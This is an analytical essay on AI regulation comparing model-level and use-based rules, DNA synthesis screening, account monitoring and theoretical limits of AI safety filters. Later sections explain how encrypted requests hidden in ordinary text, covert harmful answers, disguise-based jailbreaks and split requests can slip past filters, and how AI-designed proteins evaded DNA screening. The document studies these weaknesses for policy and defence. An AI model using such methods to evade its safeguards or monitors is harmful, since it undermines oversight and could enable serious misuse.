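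His premise may be true, but it doesn't justify regulating only applications, because developers also use their own models, as they did in the internal security evaluations that went wrong in the summer of 2026. Partly for similar reasons, an essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules on models and rules on uses may both miss the most distinctive risks, and proposes regulating large developers as companies.

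### What each kind of rule costs

Howard also objects to the cost of regulating developers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), he says that the developer of a general-purpose tool can no more guarantee that nobody will misuse it than the maker of a web browser can. If the law makes developers liable anyway, he argues, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to build such tools. a16z adds that compliance rules for model developers would burden small companies without changing whether a fraudster is liable for fraud.

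Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that restrictions on releases fall on companies that make tools and can cut off the public's access to useful ones in order to stop a small number of criminals. They also expect the restrictions to escalate. If rivals can match a new ability within months, a government that is serious about containing it will need to control open-weight models next, then access through APIs, then perhaps what researchers may publish. They cite encryption as a precedent. The US government imposed export controls on it and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software, before courts and later administrations undid the restrictions. Encryption then became the basis of online banking and commerce.

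Opponents reply that use-based rules can cost more in total because they reach many more people. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, highlights the argument that regulating by use "may sound more market-friendly" but often has a far broader scope. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) suggests how many downstream developers there are, meaning anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another company's foundation model. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. The download site Hugging Face reportedly held over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Downstream developers range from individuals to multinationals, and regulation can burden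 the smallest most.

The cost of use-based regulation depends mainly on whether it creates new duties. Enforcing existing laws against fraud or discrimination adds little burden for honest businesses. A new duty to assess and document every AI product before sale could fall on thousands of firms, while a duty to test the most capable models would fall on perhaps 20. Cost is therefore a strong argument for use-based rules only if they enforce existing law or add new duties for a few dangerous uses.

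### Who gets to hold the models

Howard also warns that regulating models would concentrate power, even if compliance were free. Nobody can make a general-purpose model impossible to misuse, he argues, so a regulator that insists on safety will end up keeping the public away from the model itself. People will get a narrow service such as ChatGPT, while those inside the company keep the full version. As AI becomes more powerful, insiders will gain a greater advantage over everyone else, including the governments meant to supervise them. Others will then try to steal the weights, train their own models, or gain positions of power at the companies and agencies in charge. If developers need a licence, the board that grants it decides who may build the technology, and established companies have a strong incentive to influence it.

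*AI as Normal Technology* also uses the warning about a single point of failure to argue against model-level rules. It cites the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many people used the same system. The scientists who wanted the EU to regulate foundation models concluded that the law should make the shared model safer, while Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the law should avoid pushing everyone towards a few models.

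The argument about power gained a real example in 2026. In April, Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for public release and gave it to about 50 selected industry partners, as Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports. Fable 5, the public version, came out on 9 June. Three days later, Amazon told the White House that Fable could be jailbroken, and the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the company could comply only by cutting off every customer. The department lifted the order on 30 June. According to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, the Commerce Secretary said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on future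 releases and report malicious activity.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) notes that the government acted soon after a public dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models, which raised the suspicion that officials could use safety controls to punish a company that displeased them. Customers abroad also learned that Washington could withdraw overnight a model they relied on.

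This is good evidence that control over models is a form of political power, but weaker evidence against a statute that requires developers to test their models and secure the weights. Such a law need not decide who may use a model, and developers would know their duties in advance. Leaving models unregulated would not disperse power by itself either. Howard lists other advantages that the largest companies have, such as Google's data and its own chips and data centres.

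Supporters of wide access sometimes point out that the frightening incidents have come from the most safety-conscious laboratories, while wide distribution has done little visible harm. In *Locked Down*, Leicht calls that argument dishonest because only those laboratories have had models above a certain level of danger so far. He expects bad actors and less secure developers to catch up.

Some critics of restriction concede part of this. The Stimson Center grants that holding Mythos back for a time may have been right. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions might help in the short run, and that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They disagree with supporters of model-level regulation about how much a few months matter. They argue that if control gains only a few months, governments should put most of their effort into making hospitals, power grids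 and small agencies harder to attack.

### Renting a model you cannot inspect

Use-based regulation places its duties on the businesses that deploy AI, which may be unable to carry them out. A firm that reaches a model through an API cannot look inside it, remove parts of it or alter it freely. Alex Engler adds in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (2022) that providers charge by the amount of data, so extensive routine testing becomes expensive. Williams and colleagues also point to research finding that fine-tuning a model on harmless, widely used data can accidentally weaken its safeguards, which a firm with limited access may never notice.

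Engler, who favours regulating by use, makes a drastic proposal that a developer wanting to sell its model for hiring, medicine, education, finance or other high-risk purposes should have to hand over the model itself, along with documentation of its data and training. The buyer could then test the model inside the finished product for as long as it liked, and the law could hold the buyer responsible for the results. Regulators would not need to define general-purpose AI or divide duties along the supply chain. That would be a gain, because unclear lines between a model and the system around it lead to misplaced duties and gaps in enforcement, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns.

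Developers have commercial reasons to refuse, which Engler thinks lawmakers should override where the stakes are high. He acknowledges that his proposal does nothing to stop malicious use and probably makes it slightly worse, since more people would hold the model. That risk has grown since 2022. If every seller of recruitment software held the weights of a model that can break into a defended network, thieves would have many more places to steal them from. For the most capable models, wider testing rights and better documentation seem safer than sharing the weights. Having the weights is not enough anyway, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) criticizes the documentation of models that people can already download.

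Williams and colleagues would divide the duties between original and downstream developers. They expect that the original developers will have to guard against dangerous modifications, because these developers have the resources and can restrict what customers change. But a rule for original developers alone would leave some of the risk unaddressed. Williams and colleagues cite a survey of methods for improving finished models. Most of the methods raised test performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have done, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They think regulating downstream developers directly may be justified where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

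### A hiring tool and a pathogen

Suppose a software firm builds a tool on a rented foundation model, and an employer uses it to sort job applications. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, bias can enter through unrepresentative training data, prejudices reflected in the data, or the goal somebody sets for the tool. The model's developer controls some of these sources, but it does not know what the job is, who has applied, what score leads to a rejection or whether a recruiter reads the rejected applications, all of which the employer knows or can find out.

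The use also determines how much harm is possible. If the employer uses the tool only to turn scanned CVs into text, the worst likely result is a few typing errors. If the tool rejects people automatically, it can shut a whole group out of work. *AI as Normal Technology* warns that even "hiring" may be too broad a category for the law because its tasks differ so much. The harm from automatic rejection builds up over many decisions and leaves records. An auditor can compare the rejection rates of different groups, a court can compensate the applicants, and the employer can change the tool. Supporters of model-level regulation can fairly ask that the developer supply information about the model, but the main duty belongs with the employer and the software firm.

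Suppose someone trying to grow a dangerous virus asks a model for step-by-step help. The person deploying the model is the attacker, so there is no employer to audit. Laws already forbid this use, and the attacker intends to break them. A single good answer may be enough for a trained person who has the materials and lacks one piece of technique, and no court order can undo an outbreak. By O'Keefe's standard, this is a case for acting at the model level. A refusal would also hinder people like the vaccine researcher with the same question, but there are few enough of them for a provider to vet.

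Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the attacker still has to make the virus. This requires buying materials, using specialised equipment and having skills that are hard to learn from text. Society can put barriers at each of these points, and they work whether or not the attacker used AI. The 2025 laboratory trial supports this argument for novices. A trained virologist already has the skills and may have the equipment, so the main remaining place to intervene is the purchase of materials.

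## How well do controls outside the model work?

A virologist who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence needs DNA, and usually has to order it from a company. The order shows the company exactly what the customer means to make and who the customer is, information a chatbot rarely has. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from an American think tank, bases its case for screening orders on that combination. An order for a piece of smallpox is much harder to justify than a question about growing viruses, which could come from a vaccine laboratory or an attacker.

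### How DNA companies check an order

Screening software first compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. The company also checks the customer, more closely if the software finds a match. Staff may look up the customer's employer and publications and search sanctions lists before they ship, refuse or report the order.

The software is cheap, and some versions are free. Checking customers costs more because people do most of it by hand. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate.

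Companies began screening orders for synthetic DNA without being legally required to. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first screening software to private firms in the mid-2000s. The US government followed with voluntary guidance in 2010. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen. A company that screens pays for the checks and may lose customers to a faster, cheaper rival, while the benefit goes to the public. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so suppliers have also had little reason to think the danger was urgent.

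### AI-designed proteins and the 2025 repair

Software that looks for known dangerous sequences may miss a new sequence that has the same function. Researchers led by Microsoft tested this in a study published in Science, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). Working only on computers, they used AI protein-design tools to generate variants of hazardous proteins, then checked whether the screening software flagged the DNA that encodes them.

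In an early trial, nearly all the sequences for variants of the toxin ricin passed screening at four DNA companies, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The full study used more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the companies' software did not catch them consistently. The researchers then worked with the software's makers on an update. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec.

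This partly supports downstream controls, because a few software makers could repair the weakness for many DNA companies without anyone changing the AI tools that had exposed it. But the 97% figure applies only to the variants that the researchers judged most dangerous, and only to companies that use the updated software. No one knows how many of the designs would work as real proteins, so a design that the software missed in the test may not have been a usable toxin.

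*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites later stress tests in which the updated DNA screening tools still performed unevenly. General-purpose models add to the problem, since a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored about 70% on SecureBio's test of evading DNA screening. Google DeepMind's proof of concept, SynthID Bio, is described in NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* as a watermark for AI-designed proteins that preserves their function. It could help a DNA company recognise such a design, but only if the maker of the design tool has built the watermark in.

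### Most attackers would not need AI to get past screening

The larger weakness is that many suppliers may not screen at all. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) gives a more reassuring expert estimate, that about 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. Both can be true, because the biggest companies handle a large share of orders and some smaller ones may screen without advertising it. The count of suppliers matters more for security, because an attacker can choose one that doesn't screen.

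Even companies that promise to screen have done badly in tests. In a red-team study, in which researchers play the attacker, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped pieces of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus to a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory. Those 36 included 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. IFP says that researchers have hotly debated the methods of one such study, but that several unpublished studies, done with industry and government, support the general finding. IFP's own staff had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions. Screening is difficult partly because each supplier sees only its own orders, not what the same customer has bought elsewhere.

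IFP thinks screening DNA orders would still be useful if one careless supplier remained. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio tracker that American car owners began fitting in the 1980s. Thieves could not tell which cars had a tracker, and thefts fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one. Likewise, an attacker who cannot tell which DNA suppliers screen must risk an investigation with every order.

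IFP and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande modelled an attacker who may give up before trying, find a supplier that does not screen, get caught, or try again. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% made little difference. The benefit grew quickly once the share passed 50 to 60%, and IFP set its target at 80%. The model rests on assumptions about behaviour, so the exact thresholds deserve little weight. The overall pattern is more believable, and it implies that a slow rise in the number of suppliers that volunteer to screen will not do much.

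### Who has to screen in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new national policy on screening. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, those suppliers must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
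- verify their customers;
- report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines will have to run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. NIST will test the software and the suppliers itself, whereas the government previously relied on companies' own assurances.

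None of this covers privately funded buyers, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. A later president can also rewrite the policy, and NIST's work depends on money that Congress may not provide. Wang (王), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in Science, relays an objection from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange machines already in laboratories but does not require it.

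The EU's draft Biotech Act is broader. It would bind every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect its adoption in 2027. Britain has had detailed but voluntary guidance since 2024. In August 2026 ministers were considering a law, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

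| Jurisdiction | Who must screen or buy from those who do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federally funded life-science researchers and their suppliers | Policy issued; full force in October 2027 |
| European Union | All businesses making or selling synthetic nucleic acids there | Proposal; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Nobody; guidance only | Ministers considering a law |

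National rules can affect suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that Americans buy 30 to 40% of synthetic DNA. They think a rule for the whole US market could plausibly reduce risk from about half of the world's orders, since foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. IFP found a German company that had adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for US grants. China has the most suppliers of gene-length DNA, about a third of the total, and no national screening rule, though major Chinese companies such as BGI belong to the consortium.

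The American approach fits poorly with IFP's argument about uncertainty, because researchers must be able to find out which suppliers are certified, and an attacker probably can too. A mandate for every supplier would avoid that problem, and bills in both houses of Congress would impose one. Scientists and technology executives, including the Nobel laureate David Baker and OpenAI's Sam Altman, asked for such a law in an open letter in June 2026.

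### Repairing software before someone attacks it

Computer security also has controls that use information unavailable to the model. An email scanner, for example, can inspect an attachment and check a link against a list of known malicious addresses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these tools the best defence against phishing, whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

Attacks on software flaws need a different defence, which is to repair the flaws before attackers can use them. Someone finds a flaw and tells the software's maker, preferably in private. The maker writes a fix (a patch), tests that it breaks nothing else, and publishes it. Then everyone who runs the software has to install it. AI can help both defenders and attackers find flaws faster, which is one reason to give defenders a powerful model before the public gets it.

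Fixing a software flaw usually takes longer than finding it. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so unpatched machines can become more exposed on the day it comes out. Microsoft released the relevant patch two months before the WannaCry worm struck in May 2017, yet the worm still spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals.

Events in 2026 suggest how much faster attacks can be than repairs. GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into the British AI Security Institute's hardest test network in less than a day, though this doesn't directly measure how soon criminals exploit a newly found flaw. Repairs can take months even for well-equipped organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI know the details of the cryptographic weaknesses they disclosed in December and have plenty of engineers, yet moving their own systems to safer methods will take them into 2027. Replacing cryptography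 is a bigger job than installing a routine patch, but a hospital or a town council would probably take longer than these companies to do either.

Patching does not help when an attacker has a working password, as in some of the summer's incidents with models under internal evaluation. Finding weaknesses faster would not by itself have stopped the AI-driven attacks that the British cyber agency reported in November, because the defenders' problem was fixing old ones.

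The law requires some of this work. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency ordered civilian federal agencies to fix listed flaws by set deadlines. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of connected products to handle flaws and supply security updates, and most of its requirements are due to take effect in December 2027. Requiring makers to supply updates does not ensure that anyone installs them on old servers. A company can fix flaws fastest when it controls every copy of the software, as with an online service, because it can then fix them for all users at once.

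### A customer's history

Providers of hosted models can watch for misuse across an account as well as within a single exchange. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this easier than making the model itself safe, and a hypothetical example shows why. If one account in 100,000 belongs to someone planning harm, and such people are five times as likely as honest researchers to ask a certain kind of question, a user who asks one such question still has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being dangerous. A filter that blocked the question would almost always block an honest person.

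Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the user is dangerous. After five unrelated signs of the same strength, the odds are about 1 to 32, which might justify having a person look at the account. After eight, they are nearly 4 to 1. Real signs overlap, so the odds rise more slowly, but the provider can also add evidence from outside the conversation, such as whether the customer's institute exists. A reviewer can take days to decide, while a filter has only moments to work. The prospect of suspension or prosecution may also deter some people from trying.

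Because of the delay, a review may finish days after the model has answered, too late to withhold the answer. Closing the account partway through a fraud that needs thousands of messages still prevents much of the harm. Closing it may prevent nothing if the user is a trained virologist who lacked only one piece of technique, although the provider can still alert the authorities.

Developers have begun to publish cases, such as the five possible bioweapons cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat assessment. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic stressed how hard it is to determine intent when sophisticated users can hide their motives. It concluded that safe access to this kind of material requires signals about the account and the institution behind it, and enough stored data to identify misuse. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position, though Anthropic also applies filters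 and refusals to the same users.

The five cases show that monitoring catches some users, but they don't give a detection rate because nobody knows how many similar users it missed. Because access is resold, the person typing may not be the account holder. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that developers disclosed too little for anyone to judge how well monitoring worked, and named a report by Microsoft and OpenAI on hacking groups as a rare exception. More case reports will not fully answer that complaint. Outsiders could measure detection better by running suspicious test accounts and counting how many the provider notices, much as researchers did with their orders to DNA companies.

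### Where an attacker has to pass

IFP and its partners spent several months comparing more than 200 points at which someone could interrupt the making of a biological weapon, from pipettes to safety cabinets. Synthetic DNA looked the most promising. Most ways of engineering a dangerous virus need it, few companies can make long pieces of it well, and an order for it gives some indication of its purpose, which an order for pipettes barely does. According to Wang, Gronvall cautions that people can alter DNA without making it from scratch, and also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

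Computer intrusion has no equivalent supplier. An attacker needs only a computer, a connection and a target with an unfixed weakness, and millions of owners decide when to fix the weaknesses in their own machines. Hosted models offer a single point of control, since every request passes through the provider's servers, but an attacker can avoid it by running an open-weight model on a private machine.

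The same attacker would still have to obtain DNA. Screening works the same way whichever model, if any, gave the advice, so as open-weight models improve, screening becomes more valuable and its gaps become more dangerous. In June 2026, IFP counted fewer than 50 people in the world working full-time on the security of DNA synthesis, and none working full-time on benchtop machines.

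## What can an output filter not catch, even in principle?

A DNA company can hold a suspicious order for days, but a filter on a hosted model has to judge every request while the user waits. Providers therefore make their filters much smaller and faster than the models they protect. Better training can make a small filter more accurate, but cryptographers have asked whether a filter with less computing power than the model will always miss some harmful content, however well it is trained.

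Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that for some models it does. Their co-author Shafi Goldwasser is the cryptographer whom Anthropic and OpenAI cited in their December statement. The paper has one theorem about input filters and another about output filters, and both proofs hide harmful material inside a device called a time-lock puzzle.

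### Ten squarings and a shortcut

A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can read, but only after a set amount of computing. Making the puzzle takes very little computing. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the best-known version in 1996. The solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number.

Take 1,081 as the fixed number and start with 3. The first two squarings give 9 and 81. The square of 81 is 6,561, which leaves a remainder of 75. Ten squarings give:

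3 → 9 → 81 → 75 → 220 → 836 → 570 → 600 → 27 → 729 → 670

The solution is 670. Each step needs the result of the step before, so sharing the work among many computers doesn't speed it up. To make the puzzle take longer to solve, its maker asks for more squarings.

The maker has a shortcut because she produced 1,081 by multiplying two primes, 23 and 47. Squaring 3 ten times raises it to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A rule from number theory lets anyone who knows the two primes replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (23 − 1) × (47 − 1), which is 1,012. The remainder is 12, and 3¹² is 531,441, which again leaves 670 when divided by 1,081. For a puzzle of a billion squarings, the reduced exponent would still be below 1,012, so the maker's work would hardly grow.

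It is easy to work out that 1,081 is 23 times 47, but a real puzzle uses a number hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to split into its primes in a reasonable time. The maker encrypts a message with the solution as the key, and the message stays secret until somebody has done the squarings.

Cryptographers have looked for a faster method for decades, but nobody has proved that none exists. A large quantum computer would break this version. Other versions may resist quantum computers, but the theorem on input filters uses this one. An earlier version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) left open whether the proof extends to these alternatives.

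### A harmful request inside an ordinary one

The theorem on input filters assumes a varied supply of innocent requests that the filter has to let through. For any such supply, there is a model, and a way of writing harmful requests to it, so that no filter running much faster than the model can tell them from the innocent ones.

The proof relies on how language models choose words. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a random number determines which one it picks. Different random numbers produce different sentences, all of them ordinary. Ball and colleagues devised a reversible way of picking words, so that someone who has the finished sentence can recover the random numbers.

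In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, locks the key in a time-lock puzzle, and makes the result look like random numbers. A sentence written with those numbers reads like any other. The model in the proof recovers the numbers, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. When it gets an innocent request, it almost always finds nothing hidden and answers normally. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the numbers from random ones.

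The attacker and the model share no secret, so any user could write such a request. If they do share one, perhaps because somebody planted it during training, even a filter slower than the model fails, and the proof needs a weaker cryptographic assumption. The paper also covers filters that rewrite a request before passing it on. For some models, these fail too if text can be marked in a way that survives the rewriting.

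A filter is "much faster" than its model in this theorem if it takes fewer than about *t* to the power ε steps when the model takes *t*, where ε is some fraction below one that the proof does not specify. If ε were one half and the model took a million steps, the theorem would cover filters of up to about a thousand steps. It might not cover a filter that takes a tenth as many steps as its model. Ball and colleagues therefore go further than their theorem when they conclude that resources for safety "must match or exceed" those for capability.

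### An answer that takes time to unlock

An output filter sees the answer as well as the request, and the second theorem covers filters that run for longer than the model. This time the model writes an ordinary-looking answer whose choice of words encodes locked harmful content that a reader with enough time can unlock.

According to this theorem, for every model whose answers vary enough, there is a second model of similar speed whose answers count as harmful under some measure of harm, but which no efficient filter can tell from the first model's answers.

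The measure of harm represents an answer's eventual effects in the world. Neither the model nor the filter can access it during use, though both may have learned from past examples of harmful and harmless answers. In the proof, the measure opens the lock and scores the contents. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which restates the theorem in a more general framework, replaces the score with a yes or no.

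The two theorems make different assumptions:

| | Input filters | Output filters |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter sees | The request | The request and the answer |
| How long it may run | Much less time than the model | More time than the model, but not enough to solve the puzzle |
| What it must let through | A varied supply of innocent requests | The varied answers of an ordinary model |
| Cryptography | Time-lock puzzles are secure | Time-lock puzzles are secure |
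| The model | Finds and obeys hidden requests | Hides harmful content in its answers |
| What counts as harm | Any definition | A measure that nobody can consult during use |

In the main version of the second proof, opening the lock takes so long that no real attacker could wait for it. A shorter lock would also work, according to the preprint, but a filter with enough time could open that one too. A practical attack would need a lock that takes too long for the provider to open but not for the attacker. Such a lock is conceivable, since an attacker might spend a week computing one answer, and a provider cannot do that for millions of answers a day.

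### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems prove only that some model exists for which filters fail, not that any model on the market is like that. The preprint acknowledges that the constructed models may behave in a "contrived" way, but argues that contrived weaknesses have a history of becoming real ones. Its example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that people regarded as a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million.

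Some direct evidence also comes from Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), which reports that researchers inspired by the theorem used a far simpler disguise to get forbidden answers from Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. So a model can sometimes decode text that its safeguards cannot. However, a provider that learns of one disguise can train a filter to detect it. The theorem shows that no set of such repairs can be complete, but only for the models constructed in its proof.

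The output theorem is weakest for the dangers that most worry regulators. Ball and colleagues point out that if harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build. An expert could recognise clear instructions for growing a dangerous virus, so in principle a filter could too. The paper's example of a hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain kinds of client. The harm depends on what happens after somebody carries out the plan.

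Quanta's headline is therefore too strong. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is more careful, saying that computational limits on checking AI systems make a general procedure for certifying them in open-ended use unlikely, but don't make every narrower system or property hard to check.

Ball and colleagues ask about every possible model because they have in mind an outside body that must make an untrusted model safe without seeing inside it. Its filter must therefore work whatever the model turns out to be. A provider is in a better position because it trained the model and can test it for hidden behaviour. It can also build a filter that reads the model's internal calculations as well as its words, a kind of filter the theorems do not cover.

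### Whether judgment has to be inside the model

The 2025 preprint drew the philosophical conclusion that an aligned AI system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment". The 2026 version moved this claim from the title and abstract to an appendix, as one possible interpretation. The change was wise, because the theorems show only that a judge without access to a model's internals cannot guarantee the safety of every model. Concluding that judgment belongs inside the model would also require showing that it works better there.

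A judge that could follow the model's calculations might catch the harmful content in the second proof, because the model itself puts it into the answer. But when the harm depends on later events, the model can't foresee it any better than the filter can. The paper also says that the attack on Gemini and the others got past safeguards trained into the models themselves, so those models already had some internal judgment, and it didn't stop the attack.

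Ball and colleagues apply their argument to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others for a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but pursue no goals, and could act as a guardrail for systems that do. They object that the guardrail would have to be as intelligent as the system it checks, and that it is then unclear why anyone would use the untrusted system. That is a fair question about cost, but no theorem answers it. Two systems of equal ability may still differ in what they are trained to do and which tools they can use. People routinely have one accountant check another's work without concluding that either is redundant.

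### Policies that no program can decide

Ball and colleagues study what filters can do in limited time. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, ask what a filter could do with as much time as it needed. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden answers. A policy is decidable if some program can correctly determine, for any answer and in finite time, whether the policy forbids it.

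Their main theorem applies to a model that can produce every possible finite text. A perfect filter for such a model would block all the forbidden answers and let all the others through. Such a filter can exist if and only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, any filter will misjudge infinitely many answers, so a filter that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many permitted answers.

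A filter can always check whether an output contains a phrase from a banned list, but no filter can correctly decide, for every program, whether it would ever delete a user's files. For any program, one can build a longer one that first simulates it harmlessly and then, if the simulation finishes, deletes the files. The longer program deletes the files only if the original finishes, so a perfect filter could determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that in every case.

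Amer and colleagues prove a similar result for a policy against messages that lead their recipient to do harm. The proof assumes a recipient who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They say that this is not a theorem about persuading people.

Real models stop at a maximum length, so the number of possible answers is finite and a perfect filter exists in principle. It could be a table with the right verdict for each answer, though the table would be enormous. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ texts of just 100 characters, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy no single method can produce the right filter for every length. But this doesn't show that a good filter for one particular length is impossible, or even that it would require a lot of computation. For a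 deployed model, limited computing time is the more relevant obstacle, and Ball and colleagues' theorems deal with that limit.

Undecidability also doesn't determine how often a filter will be wrong, because even infinitely many mistakes can all fall on texts that nobody will ever write. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and keeps the rate of wrongly blocked permitted answers below any chosen level above zero.

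But an attacker does not follow the usual pattern of use. The paper calculates a lower limit on the expected loss per use by multiplying the share of uses that come from attackers, the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and the loss that follows. Suppose one use in a million comes from an attacker, one in a hundred of those uses succeeds, and each success costs $10 billion. The expected loss is then at least $100 per use, even if the filter is almost never wrong about anyone else.

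Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that the chance of a harmful answer never reaches zero. Safety fine-tuning makes such answers less likely but not impossible, and a filter with a limited budget will miss some of those that remain. In their experiments, larger budgets reduced the rate of harmful answers until it levelled off above zero. They judged harm mostly by looking for keywords, so the remaining rate may partly reflect scoring errors. A chance above zero can also still be negligible. If each try has a one-in-a-million chance of working, an attacker needs about a million tries for a 63% chance of success, which would give a provider plenty of opportunity to notice him.

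Amer and colleagues also point out that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees every action of a running program and can stop each one. If the program tries to delete files, for example, the monitor can block the attempt without having predicted it. This is useful for AI agents, which act through software. It does not help when the harm lies in the text itself, as when a model explains a laboratory technique to a person, because the provider never sees what the person does next.

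### Pieces that are harmless one by one

Someone who wants forbidden help can split the request into questions that each look innocent, then combine the answers. Glukhov and others call this the mosaic method in a 2024 paper described by Ball and colleagues.

A cleverer filter wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the combination of a safe is 7294. Its owner picks a random number, 3851, gives it to one courier, and gives a second courier the difference, 3443. (If the random number is larger than the combination, she adds 10,000 to the combination before subtracting.) A guard who searches only one courier learns nothing about the combination, because either number alone fits every possible combination equally well. Anyone who gets both can add them and use the last four digits to open the safe. This limit holds without any cryptographic assumption, however much computing power the guard has.

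Questions about biology do not divide so cleanly, and one part of a dangerous project may still hint at the whole. But much of the work in such a project is ordinary science, so the difficulty Narayanan and Kapoor described with phishing arises here too.

Dutt and colleagues describe conversations in which every turn looks innocuous but the whole leads somewhere harmful. A filter that checks the whole conversation is more likely to catch these, and a review of the account's history covers even more. But the provider cannot see what the same person asks another company's model or reads in a textbook, just as a DNA company cannot see what its customer has ordered elsewhere.

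The method also takes skill, because the user has to know which parts the project needs, recognise wrong answers and fit the right ones together. Many of the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial failed to notice wrong answers even with no classifier blocking responses. Splitting a request therefore helps experts more than beginners, though a second model without safeguards could do some of the planning.

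Putting the safeguard inside the model does not remove this limit. A model trained to refuse harmful requests has no more information about the user's plan than a filter does. Pretraining data filtering could withhold some of the pieces, but honest biologists also need the ordinary ones. The user combines the pieces when he acts on them, for example by ordering DNA, and controls at that point do not depend on how he divided his questions.

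### From the theorems to a law

Ball and colleagues recommend that a government auditing body have access to a model's internals, including its weights. Their theorems give this some support, because someone who can only send requests and read answers cannot rule out a hidden mode of behaviour. Most firms that build applications on a rented model are in that position, so a law requiring them to guarantee, by filtering, that the model never gives dangerous help would demand something they cannot promise. This counts against one kind of use-based rule, but it does not affect rules for employers who use hiring tools or for DNA companies, because those employers and companies have other things to check.

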